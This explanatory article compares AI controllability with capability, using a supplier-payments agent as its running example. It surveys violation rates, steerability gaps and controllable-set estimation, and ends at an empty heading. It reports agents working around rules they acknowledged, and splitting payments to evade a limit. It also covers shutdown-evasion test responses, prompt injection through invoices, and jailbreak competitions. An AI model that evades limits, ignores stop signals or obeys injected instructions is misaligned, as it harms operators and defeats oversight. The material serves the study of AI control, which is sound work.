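# How reliably AI models can be controlled, as distinct from how capable they are

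## What does controllability mean, and how does it differ from capability?

Controllability is how reliably the people with authority over an AI system can stop, override, redirect or limit it while it stays useful. Capability is what the system can do when someone sets it up to perform as well as it can. Most published test scores measure capability, such as how many programming problems a model solves or how well it does on a law school entrance exam. Such a score is weak evidence of whether the same model will keep to a spending limit or halt when its owner tells it to.

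The difference matters more now that firms run AI models as agents, which take many steps toward a goal using tools such as an email account or a payment system. An agent that ignores an instruction may have already sent money by the time anyone notices, whereas a chatbot would only produce unwanted text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that doubts about the reliability and security of agents have become a barrier to their adoption.

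### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches each one to an order and sends 20 payments a day. Any payment over $500 needs the owner's approval. Capability is how well the agent does the bookkeeping, while controllability is whether it keeps to the $500 limit and stops when the owner tells it to. An agent can have both, only one, or neither.

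| | Low controllability | High controllability |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | Matches nearly every invoice correctly, but pays one for $1,800 without approval because the supplier threatens to halt deliveries | Matches nearly every invoice correctly, holds the $1,800 invoice for the owner, and halts in mid-run when she tells it to |
| **Low capability** | Misreads amounts and names, and goes on paying after the owner has told it to stop | Misreads amounts and names, but never sends more than $500 and stops at once |

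A buyer who looked only at the bookkeeping would rank the two agents in the top row as equals. The owner would probably notice a low-capability agent within a week, because wrong payments bring complaints. A capable agent that breaks its limits is harder to catch, since months of correct payments give her good reason to stop checking. An agent can also stay strictly within its $500 limit and still send $480 to the wrong supplier, so high controllability does not ensure correct payments.

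### Capability, propensity, alignment and robustness

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an AI system's capabilities as the behaviors it can perform under ideal conditions. Conditions are seldom ideal, so *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. For example, an agent may be able to read handwritten invoices and still misread one on a busy day.

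*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a propensity as what a system tends to do. The payments agent, for example, might tend to pay early or to ask for approval more often than it needs to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that more of a capability consistently improves results, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. The paper gives the example of a choice among a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure $10, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. In the paper's experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted a model's success better than either did alone, which is some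 evidence that they are different things. Regulators have begun to use the distinction too. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires AI providers to consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to state falsehoods as fact, as well as its capabilities.

Alignment is how well a system's tendencies match what people intend. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues count it as one propensity among several, and Romero and colleagues prefer the word "propensity" because it is more flexible and less loaded. Robustness is how well a behavior holds up when the inputs change, especially when somebody is trying to break it. If the payments agent respects the $500 limit on ordinary invoices but ignores it whenever an invoice contains the words "urgent, pre-approved", it has the right tendency but poor robustness.

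Unlike these four terms, controllability requires that someone be giving orders. It concerns what a system does when a person with authority over it intervenes.

### Stopping, overriding, redirecting and limiting

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment alone cannot make AI safe. They define a controllable system as one that remains "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable by explicit control signals" while it is running, and that stays as useful as usual when nobody is sending such a signal. The owner of the small firm interrupts her agent if she sends a stop signal after the day's eighth payment and the ninth does not go out. She overrides it if she refuses an invoice it has queued for payment and the invoice stays unpaid. She redirects it by telling it to pay the oldest invoices first from now on, and she constrains it with the $500 limit.

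The definition covers only explicit signals. If the owner would have objected to a payment but had given no instruction that covered it, the agent may have shown poor judgment, but it has not escaped her control. The system must also yield reliably, so controllability is a matter of rates, and formal measures need more than one of them. Even an agent that breaks its limit on only one payment in a hundred will do so about once every five working days if it makes 20 payments a day. Without the condition about usefulness, an agent that refuses to pay anybody could count as controllable, since it never exceeds $500.

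Li and colleagues list five properties that such a system needs. Authority means that the owner's limit outranks both a supplier's request and the agent's own plan. Interruptibility means that after a stop, the agent must not make the same payment through another tool or by handing the job to a second agent. Runtime enforceability means that something blocks a forbidden payment during operation, whereas training only makes one less likely. Persistence means that a limit set on Monday still binds on Friday, after a hundred payments. Auditability requires a log of what the agent did and when, so that the owner can check whether her stop worked.

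Li and colleagues distinguish controllability from alignment. They say alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability concerns what happens when the default is unsafe or in dispute. Their tests fit this distinction, since agents often acknowledged a restriction and then worked around it. One could still object that a well-aligned agent would defer to its owner, so a failure to stop would only show that its training was incomplete. This objection has some force for any agent whose only stopping mechanism is the model itself, because a stop command then works only if the model has learned to obey it.

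Other writers use different terms or define control differently. US defense frameworks use the term "governability", which *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) describes as a model's susceptibility to control by its developers and deployers, who can disengage it if necessary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) relates control to setting and achieving goals. On this account, control is something a person has, and people can lose some of it to AI far weaker than superintelligence. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, use "controllability" for a model's control over its own written reasoning. This is a different property, and an undesirable one, because a model could use it to suppress signs of misbehavior.

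### Authorized and unauthorized steerability

An agent that readily follows instructions may follow them just as readily when they come from the wrong people. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines steerability as how effectively engineering interventions can change an AI system's behavior. The paper distinguishes authorized steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behavior they intend, from unauthorized steerability, the ability of attackers to draw out behavior that the rules forbid.

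Suppose the owner writes to her agent that a supplier has moved to a new bank account. The next day a fraudster puts the same sentence, with a different account number, into the small print of an invoice. The second message is a prompt injection, an instruction that a third party plants in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow it. An agent that obeys both messages is highly steerable in both senses, and the firm loses money, while one that ignores both is safe from this fraud but no use to the owner. Authorized steerability should be high for safety, so that the owner can stop the agent, and unauthorized steerability should be low for security. It is difficult to achieve both because the same techniques often serve the owner and the fraudster alike.

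Hoscilowicz gave models from the Qwen3 family 76 scenarios designed to draw out behavior such as evading shutdown or self-replication. He ended each prompt with a short instruction either to put uninterrupted completion of the task first or to be transparent and comply with overrides. A 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model produced the unwanted kind of response in 82% of cases with the first instruction and 3% with the second. These were written answers scored by another model, so they do not establish what an agent with real tools would do. Both instructions also entered through the same channel, so the experiment measured how much a prompt can change a model's responses but did not test whether a model can tell an owner's prompt from an intruder's.

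The problem is worse for Qwen3 because it is an open-weight family, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. An attacker can then retrain the model to remove its refusals, just as a builder can retrain it to add them. Hoscilowicz judges that the only widely used way to keep authorized steerability high and unauthorized steerability lower is currently to withhold the parameters and let users reach the model through the provider's servers. Attackers can still use prompts, for example by emailing instructions to an agent that handles supplier payments.

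The two kinds of steerability are connected, so one can't be freely traded for the other. Li and colleagues rightly include prompt injection among the things a persistent limit must survive, because a fraudster who can talk the agent out of the $500 limit has taken control away from the owner.

### Controlling the model and controlling the system around it

The owner can write her limit into the agent's instructions, or choose a model trained to respect such instructions. Both methods depend on the model, and both fail if it produces a payment order for $1,800 anyway. She can also install a filter (a separate program that inspects every proposed payment), withhold the agent's permission to add new payees, or ask the bank to reject every transfer above $500. The bank's rule is a hard limit, meaning that software or an institution outside the model enforces it and nothing the model writes can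 change it.

Li and colleagues make the same distinction between internal and external mechanisms. Internal mechanisms change the model's objectives, its parameters, its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) or the way it generates text. External mechanisms constrain what goes into the model, what comes out and what actions follow. Hoscilowicz instead sorts interventions by whether they happen in training or at deployment, which is a different distinction. For example, an instruction in a prompt is given at deployment but still acts through the model.

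Li and colleagues argue that neither approach is enough alone. Training and instructions influence what a model is likely to do but don't guarantee it. Filters tend to check one action at a time and miss where a series of actions is leading. The bank's rule has the same weakness. An agent facing an $800 invoice could send two payments of $400, which would follow the rule but defeat the owner's purpose. A hard limit does still bound the possible loss. If the bank also caps the number of payments at 20 a day, the agent can lose at most $10,000 a day, however badly the model behaves.

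A model and the system that contains it can therefore differ in how controllable they are. A model that often disregards instructions may be tolerable behind the bank's two caps, but would not be with a company credit card and an open browser.

### Where the idea comes from, and how far it separates from capability

The term "controllability" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics behind autopilots and industrial regulators. A system is controllable in this sense if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, applies this vocabulary of states and transitions to AI. It allows the controller to be a human or another external agent, and it discusses at length how control is transferred,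 including the resources a handover requires and the uncertainty it involves. For example, an owner who takes over halfway through a batch of payments needs to know which ones have already gone out. However, the control-theory definition is too weak for AI safety because it requires only that a suitable input exists. Almost any model will stop for some prompt, but that doesn't help an owner if the model ignores her instruction to stop.

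A second line of work began with the incentives of agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent may learn to avoid interruption, because an unfinished task earns it less. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong wrote about "safely interruptible" agents in 2016, and research on corrigibility concerns agents that accept correction and shutdown. Researchers in the later field of AI control look for measures that work even if the model tries to defeat them.

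The most direct comparison of controllability and capability is an informal proposal to split a system's effectiveness into intelligence and controllability. Effectiveness is what a person can do with the system that she could not do, or could not do as fast, without it. Intelligence, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If the agent did all the work and the owner could convey her goals to it perfectly, the outcome would depend only on the agent's intelligence, so any shortfall from that outcome must come from imperfect control. This argument is harder to apply when the person does part of the work herself, because it is unclear whose ability produced the result.

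A deeper problem is that following an instruction takes capability. An agent told to "pay nothing above $500, and leave disputed invoices alone" cannot follow the second part if it cannot recognize a dispute. If it cannot convert currencies, it will sooner or later break the limit on a foreign invoice, however deferential it is. Hoscilowicz's figures are consistent with this. When the prompt demanded compliance, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without instruction training still gave the unwanted response in 25% of cases, compared with 3% for the trained version of the same size. Capability and controllability are therefore distinct but not independent, and subtracting capability from effectiveness does not leave controllability.

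The owner can often tell whether capability or control failed in a particular case. She can ask the agent, outside of live payments, whether a given foreign invoice exceeds $500. A wrong answer points to a lack of capability. If the agent answers correctly but then pays the invoice without her approval, control more likely failed. The bank's hard limit rejects the transfer in both cases, so it works without this diagnosis.

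## How can controllability be measured?

A single unapproved payment over $500 proves that the agent can break its limit, but the owner also needs to know how often it will. Researchers study such questions by running a system many times under conditions they choose, and they use three measures. The violation rate is the share of trials in which a system breaks a limit it was given. The steerability gap is how much a system's behavior changes when a tester replaces an instruction with its opposite. The controllable set is the range of outputs that a user can get the system to produce from nearly any starting point.

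| Measure | What the tester varies | What the tester scores | A good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Situations that put a limit under pressure | Whether the system broke the limit | Close to zero, with permitted work still done |
| Steerability gap | Two opposite instructions added to the same prompts | How often the unwanted behavior appears under each | Large if only the rightful operator can give the instruction, small if an attacker can |
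| Controllable set | Starting prompts and the inputs that follow | Which outputs the system produces | Covers every wanted output, and each output matches its request |

### The violation rate

The violation rate is the number of trials with a violation divided by the total number of trials, so it depends on what counts as a trial. If an agent makes 20 payments a day, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking its limit, its violation rate is 1% when each payment is a trial but about 18% when each day is a trial.

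The tester must also decide whether a blocked attempt counts. If the bank rejects an order for $1,800, the model has still broken the limit, even though the system around it blocked the order. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counted both attempted and completed prohibited transfers, and scored unsafe written advice separately. With a transfer tool, Llama 3.1 attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of trials under ordinary conditions. Without the tool, its written answers to the same prompts contained no violations, so a test of those answers alone would have missed this behavior.

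*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful test, with 97 office scenarios in which an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one, a research grant payment needs two signatures but has only one. The rule appeared either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task referred to. The software running the agent either let it stop when it chose or, in what the paper calls the persistence condition, told it to finish and sent it back to work up to six times. A program then checked the logs to see whether the agent had changed the item the rule protected, so the score did not depend on the agent's own account.

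Averaged over 12 open models, the violation rate was 4.7% when the user stated the rule and the agent was free to stop. It was 43.6% when the rule was in a document and the software kept sending the agent back to the task. In the scenarios about moving money without approval, the rates were 0.9% and 35.7%. A violation rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, so the owner of the payments agent should test the $500 limit where she will actually write it.

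An agent can also score well by doing nothing. To catch this, Lee and colleagues ran every scenario a third way, with no rule and with circumstances that permitted the action. GLM 5.3 broke document rules in only 1.0% of persistent runs and took the permitted action in 94.3% of the runs without a rule, so its low violation rate did not come from a general tendency not to act. The smaller model gpt-oss-20b took the permitted action in only 63.9% of the runs without a rule and often used no work tool. Some of the trials in which it kept the rule therefore show only that it failed to do the job.

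The same test helps separate control from capability. In 98.3% of the 1,016 persistent runs that broke a document rule, the agent had opened the text of the rule before it first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 violations judged by another model, the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87. Poor reading therefore does not explain most of these violations.

A rate also needs a margin of error. Persistence raised gpt-oss-120b's violation rate on document rules by 24.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.5 to 32.0. Lee and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole scenarios, which is sensible because each scenario came in two near-identical versions that are not independent evidence. GLM 5.3's rate of 1.0% comes from two violations in 194 runs, which is compatible with a true rate above 3%.

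Violation rates from different tests are seldom comparable. *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under complex constraints, found violations in more than half of cases for every model, and in 87% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Many of these violations involved making more tool calls than allowed. That breaks a real limit, but it is less serious than paying out money without a required signature.

### The steerability gap

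The steerability gap measures how much a model's behavior changes when its instructions change, whereas a violation rate treats the instructions as fixed. Hoscilowicz calculated the gap from an experiment on shutdown evasion and similar behavior in Qwen3 models. He ran each of 76 scenarios with two opposite suffixes, one putting the task first and the other demanding compliance with overrides. A judge model, GPT-5.2, sorted the responses into four classes: the unwanted behavior, a meaningful answer without it, a refusal on safety grounds, or unusable text.

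The gap is the percentage of unwanted responses under the first suffix minus the percentage under the second, excluding unusable text. For Qwen3-30B Instruct, the gap was 78.87 percentage points (81.69% − 2.82%).

Whether 79 points is a good score depends on whether only the owner can write the suffix or a supplier can also put one in an invoice. Hoscilowicz also does not report any runs without a suffix, so the gap does not show how much of the change came from provoking the behavior and how much from suppressing it. A model that behaves well by default could have the same gap as one that behaves badly. A more useful test for the payments agent would send the same instruction through both the owner's channel and an invoice. An agent that obeys 98 times in 100 when the instruction comes from the owner, and 2 times in 100 when it comes from an invoice, has the separation the owner needs.

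Refusals also make the figure harder to interpret. Qwen3-30B Instruct refused 19.72% of the time under the suffix that demanded compliance, compared with 12.68% under the other suffix. A model can widen its gap by refusing more, and the experiment has no equivalent of the runs without a rule in *Unfinished-Bench*, so it would not show the resulting loss of usefulness. *RealControlBench* (2026) scores control and task performance together. It found that better control can coexist with lower accuracy, and that plain prompting remains competitive with methods that alter a model's internal activations.

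Hoscilowicz names three limits: the test is small, the judging is automated, and the rates may depend on how the prompts are worded. The percentages for the 30-billion-parameter Instruct model correspond to 58 and 2 answers out of 71, which suggests that five scenarios were left out of the scoring. Two answers in 71 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 10%. He advises against reading anything into differences of a few points, but the gap between these two rates is 79 points, far too large for sampling error to explain. The wording is a more serious concern than the sample size, because the experiment used only one suffix of each kind, and another phrasing of the same demand might have worked less well.

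Steerability also depends on the method of steering. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model CrystalCoder could express anger in response to prompts before researchers could produce the same behavior by adjusting its internal activations. The adjustment began to work only after about 68% of training. This is good evidence that a model can have a behavior without being steerable toward it by a given method, so we can infer little about other methods from a low steerability score for one.

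### The controllable set

The steerability gap compares two instructions. *GenCtrl: A Formal Controllability Toolkit for Black-Box Generative Models* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, ICLR 2026) instead examines which outputs a user can bring about at all, and from which starting points. It treats a dialogue as a control process, meaning a system whose state changes as someone gives it inputs.

The process begins with a starting prompt, x₀, such as the opening of a conversation. The user sends an input, u₀, and the model produces an output, x₁. The user may send another input, u₁, such as a correction, and the model answers again. At each turn t, a fixed scoring function converts the output into a measurement, yₜ, such as the text's length or its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. For the payments agent, each starting prompt could be the inbox from a different morning, the inputs could be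 the owner's instructions, and the measurement could be the largest payment that leaves the account.

The reachable set belongs to one starting prompt. It contains every measurement that some sequence of inputs can produce after t turns:

R(x₀, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ give yₜ = y }

A model is controllable on a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting prompt. This standard is very strict. As Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out in *Controllable AI*, a single adversarial starting prompt is enough to empty the set of outputs the model can reach from every prompt. *GenCtrl* therefore uses a softer version, the α-controllable set, which contains the outputs the model can reach from at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts. Cheng and colleagues give the example of four possible openings ("Hi", "Hello", "Hey" and a blank) and a request for a sentence of a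 certain length. If the model can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three of the four openings, those lengths form the controllable set for α = 0.25.

Deriving these sets from a large model's equations is too complicated, so *GenCtrl* estimates them by sampling. The tester divides the range of measurements into N bins, such as ten for a formality score with a tolerance of 0.1. She picks a random starting prompt, runs the dialogue many times with random inputs, and records which bins the outputs fall into. After repeating this with more starting prompts, she keeps only the bins that were reached from all of them. This requires no access to the model's internals.

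### How many runs the estimate takes

Suppose an outcome has a probability of at least p from a given starting prompt. The chance that m independent runs all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing at least one that is this likely is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no more than a chosen error δ gives the first bound of Cheng and colleagues:

m ≥ max( N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p) )

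The simplest useful case has two outcomes, safe and unsafe, so N = 2. To be 95% confident of detecting any outcome with a probability of at least 1%, the tester needs ln(0.025) / ln(0.99) = 367.04, rounded up to 368 runs from one starting prompt. The guarantee does not cover rarer outcomes. For an agent that makes 20 payments a day, 1% is a loose standard. Detecting an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000, or about one payment in two years of working days, would take nearly 37,000 runs.

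The second bound gives the number of starting prompts, k. An outcome that fewer than a share 1 − α of starting prompts can reach will turn up for all k of them with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ, provided that the estimate for each prompt is accurate. Cheng and colleagues use ε for the amount of error they tolerate in the estimated set and δ_C for the chance of exceeding it, which leads to:

k ≥ ln(ε × δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

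With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, this is ln(0.0025) / ln(0.9) = 56.87, so the tester needs 57 starting prompts.

It would be natural to multiply 57 by 368 and stop there. But the final result is reliable only if the estimates for all 57 prompts are right together. If δ_R is the error allowed for each prompt, the guaranteed overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ. With δ_R at 0.05, this comes to 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%, which is worthless. Each prompt's own error must be far smaller:

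| Error allowed per prompt (δ_R) | Runs per prompt | Total runs for 57 prompts | Guaranteed overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 368 | 20,976 | About 5% |
| 0.001 | 757 | 43,149 | About 90% |

The number of runs grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks, so roughly doubling the runs turns a useless guarantee into a fairly good one. Reaching 95% overall takes about 53,000 runs if the tester divides the permitted error well between δ_C and δ_R, which the *GenCtrl* software does automatically.

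In practice, the first bound seems to require more runs than necessary. Using Gemma3-4B, Cheng and colleagues repeated the estimate for one starting prompt 200 times at each of several sample sizes. About 40 runs were enough to reach the guaranteed confidence, although the formula required 104.

The last step of the method keeps only outcomes that turn up for every sampled prompt, so it discards many that belong in the set, an error that the bounds do not cover. When α is 0.1, an outcome that 95% of starting prompts can reach qualifies, but the chance that all 57 sampled prompts can reach it is only about 5%. In the paper's own example with four openings, each qualifying length is out of reach from one opening, so keeping only what all four can reach would leave nothing. Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate has no false negatives, but this is true only for outcomes that every prompt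 can reach. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a looser rule, which keeps outcomes that turn up for at least a share 1 − α of the sampled prompts. This avoids the error but also keeps some borderline outcomes that the strict rule would have removed. A finding in *GenCtrl* that a model reaches everything is therefore fairly secure, but a finding that it reaches little may be due to a few awkward starting prompts.

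### What GenCtrl found in text and images

In the main experiment, three small language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, had to write a story with a requested degree of formality, drawn at random between 0 and 100%. Another model had written the conversation openings used as prompts. A separate neural network scored the formality of each story. After a miss, an automatic message gave the model its score and the requested score, and said whether the text was too formal or too informal. The dialogue lasted up to five turns.

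Cheng and colleagues report coverage, the share of the whole range that lies in the estimated controllable set. Without worked examples in the request, none of the three models reached full coverage in five turns, and all leaned toward formal text. Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range. With five examples in the request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B did not.

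The paper also reports calibration, because coverage does not show whether a user gets what she asked for. Calibration includes the average distance between the requested and the produced score. With five examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for guessing. It often copied the example closest to the request and changed a few words. When asked for 25.65% formality, it scored 12.27% on the first attempt and 25.24% on the second, but when asked for 96.31%, it stayed above 99% through every correction. Overshooting was common among the models, even though each correction stated the target and the last score.

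A model's results on one task did not predict its results on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but only 7% of the range when asked for a particular average word length. It tended to use stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the word-length range and SmolLM3-3B covered 18%. The strict final step may exaggerate these failures, but it is unlikely to be the only reason for a drop from full coverage to 7%.

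In another task, the models had to produce an even or an odd number. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind, but it did not count as controllable because its success depended on the starting prompt. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* confused coverage with accuracy when it reported that the model "fails completely" here. The article is right that the study left out frontier models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and coverage was still rising with model size at that scale.

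The image tests show most clearly why coverage and calibration must be considered together. Image generators had to produce between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background, across 80 kinds of object. The best, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, but its median error was 3.52 objects. When the prompt specified a position, such as the top left corner, the models tended to put the object in the center.

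FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images across the entire range of color saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The paper's main text calls saturation uncontrollable, while its appendix describes the two models as theoretically controllable. The appendix is right under the paper's formal definition, since every level is reachable. A user who wants 30% saturation will eventually get it by generating enough images, but the request will have almost no influence on the result.

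### Reaching every wanted output and staying within the permitted set

Discussions of control often conflate whether an operator can get every output she wants with whether the system ever produces an output she doesn't permit. *GenCtrl* and *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) address the first question most directly. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, people tried to prompt a model to reproduce outputs it had already generated. Since the model had shown it could produce each one, failures pointed to poor steering rather than a lack of capability. All the models they tested did poorly.

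A $500 limit concerns the permitted set. The owner wants payments above $500 to stay out of reach unless she approves them, whatever arrives in the inbox. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into safe and unsafe to keep the number of runs manageable, but full coverage of those two outcomes would be the worst possible result for a limit, because it would mean that users can bring about the unsafe one from nearly every starting prompt.

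The rule for combining starting prompts must also change. If the agent overpays on one kind of inbox in ten, overpayment drops out of the controllable set because most inboxes do not lead to it. The owner cares about that one kind, so she needs the union of the reachable sets, meaning everything that any starting prompt can lead to, whereas *GenCtrl* takes only what the sets have in common. She can still use the first stage of the method, which estimates each reachable set separately. But even if all 43,149 runs from the 57 prompts showed no overpayment, about one starting prompt in twenty could still lead to it frequently.

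Sampling also assumes that inputs arrive at random, whereas a fraudster searches for one that works. The results apply only to prompts drawn from the distribution that the tester chose, and Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees do not transfer to a new one. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose estimates of this kind as certificates that regulators could adopt, and argue that such a certificate, unlike a benchmark score, holds independently of any particular distribution of prompts. That claim is too strong, because only the required number of runs is the same for every distribution.

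Control theory has tools for keeping a system within a permitted set of states. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) starts from harmful responses and works backward to the internal states of the model that would lead to them. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned safety classifiers to define a safe region of internal states and corrects the model when its state nears the edge of that region. Both approaches depend on a learned representation of what is harmful, so they can miss harms that the representation doesn't cover.

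The amount of a payment is much easier to define than harmful text. If the bank rejects every transfer above $500, no prompt can make the agent complete one, and the owner knows this without sampling the agent's behavior. She would still need a violation rate to find out how often the agent pays an $800 invoice as two $400 transfers.

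## Are more capable models easier or harder to control?

If the owner replaces her payments agent with a more capable model, its bookkeeping should improve, but researchers disagree about how reliably it will obey the $500 limit. Some expect control to weaken as capability grows. Others think that a system can be both very capable and very controllable, or that control depends mainly on how much work a developer puts into it. In tests so far, capability has been a poor predictor of whether a model is easier or harder to control, and models of similar capability have differed widely in how controllable they are.

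### The positions and what they predict

The usual argument that control will weaken starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to take the same intermediate steps because those steps help with almost any goal. An agent cannot pay invoices while switched off, so staying on serves its task, and a more capable agent would be better at finding ways to stay on. Hoscilowicz lists related arguments that a strong optimizer may find loopholes in its instructions, as when an agent pays an $800 invoice in two parts, and that training may produce a system that has its own goal and behaves well only during testing. He calls the predicted result control collapse, in which methods that used to suppress a misbehavior stop working or become brittle as models grow more capable and act more independently.

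Some writers argue that control has limits in principle. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes a research program for checking such arguments about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that works across many domains and can modify itself. To control such a system, people would have to detect and model its effects, compare them with what they want, and correct the difference. Ellen's premise is that nobody can decide in advance whether the builders of a self-modifying system have fully defined its aims. The program is a search for proofs that such a system will, in the long term (in practice, over a thousand years), create conditions that humans cannot survive and that no method of control can prevent.

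Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long defended a similar conclusion, argues partly from a paradox. An AI cannot obey the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying. This shows that no system can obey every possible order, but the owner of the payments agent only needs it to obey orders like "stop" and "hold anything above $500", which involve no contradiction. Such arguments also don't imply which of two models on sale today will keep to a limit better, so test results can neither confirm nor refute them.

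Hoscilowicz contrasts control collapse, the hypothesis that more capable models are harder to control, with the compatibility claim that high capability does not imply low steerability. A single system that is both highly capable and highly steerable would support the compatibility claim, even if many others were hard to control. If control depends mainly on developers' effort, capability scores should be a poor predictor of controllability, and equally capable models should differ in controllability according to who built them. The compatibility claim and the effort explanation can both be true. Control collapse is easier to disprove because it predicts that more capable models should be clearly harder to control.

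### Capability and resistance to attack

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares models' scores on a test of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) with how well the same models resist attacks. It found that differences in GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, or a correlation of about 0.31).

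*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their policies. The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable, but some comparisons did not fit the trend. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two had similar capabilities, and GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. More time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist attacks a little and barely helped o3-mini.

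*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a later competition, reports a correlation of the same strength, −0.31, between GPQA scores and attack success. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if there were no real relationship, chance would still produce a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, with success rates of 0.5% against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. The difference between families was much greater, with attacks succeeding 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship model.

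The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into them. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak one system as another released six months earlier. The institute also points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack. If the filter that monitors the model is weaker than the model, an attacker can switch to a language or code that only the model understands.

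This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the testers' experience with the companies, because the Institute's chart doesn't measure effort. It has to apply to individual models as well as to companies, because o3-mini and o4-mini come from the same developer. The Institute allows for this when it says that companies choose which systems get their most advanced safeguards.

More capable models may also be less affected by accidental errors. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models office tasks with missing, irrelevant or wrong information in the request, the procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much performance as the others, but with only ten models the correlation between capability and performance loss was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash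 were one point apart on the capability index, yet on one of the two benchmarks the errors lowered Pro's score by 4.4% and Flash's by 46.6%.

### Larger and smaller models from one developer

Comparing models of different sizes from one family removes many of the differences between developers. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for text with a given degree of formality. Coverage, the share of the formality range that a model could reach, rose with size up to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion and leveled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output.

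Users could therefore get more kinds of output from larger models, but those models were not much better at producing the kind requested. Being able to produce a wider range of outputs does not help a model stay within a limit.

Hoscilowicz compared Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on the scenarios about shutdown evasion and similar behavior. When the prompt demanded compliance, the larger instruction-tuned model gave the unwanted response in 2 of 71 cases (2.82%) and the smaller one in 3 (4.23%). Among the versions trained to reason at length, the larger model gave it in 3 cases (4.23%) and the smaller one in 7 (9.86%). Hoscilowicz takes this as a sign that capability and control can improve together, but differences of one and four answers show at most that control did not get much worse in the larger models.

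Refusals may also explain part of the improvement. The larger instruction-tuned model refused 19.72% of the time under this prompt, compared with 5.63% for the smaller one. The steerability gap also counts responses to the opposite instruction. It grew with size for the instruction-tuned models, from 68 to 79 percentage points, but shrank slightly for the reasoning models and for models without instruction training. Part of the growth came from the larger instruction-tuned model giving more unwanted responses when the prompt encouraged them.

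### Safety scores that track capability

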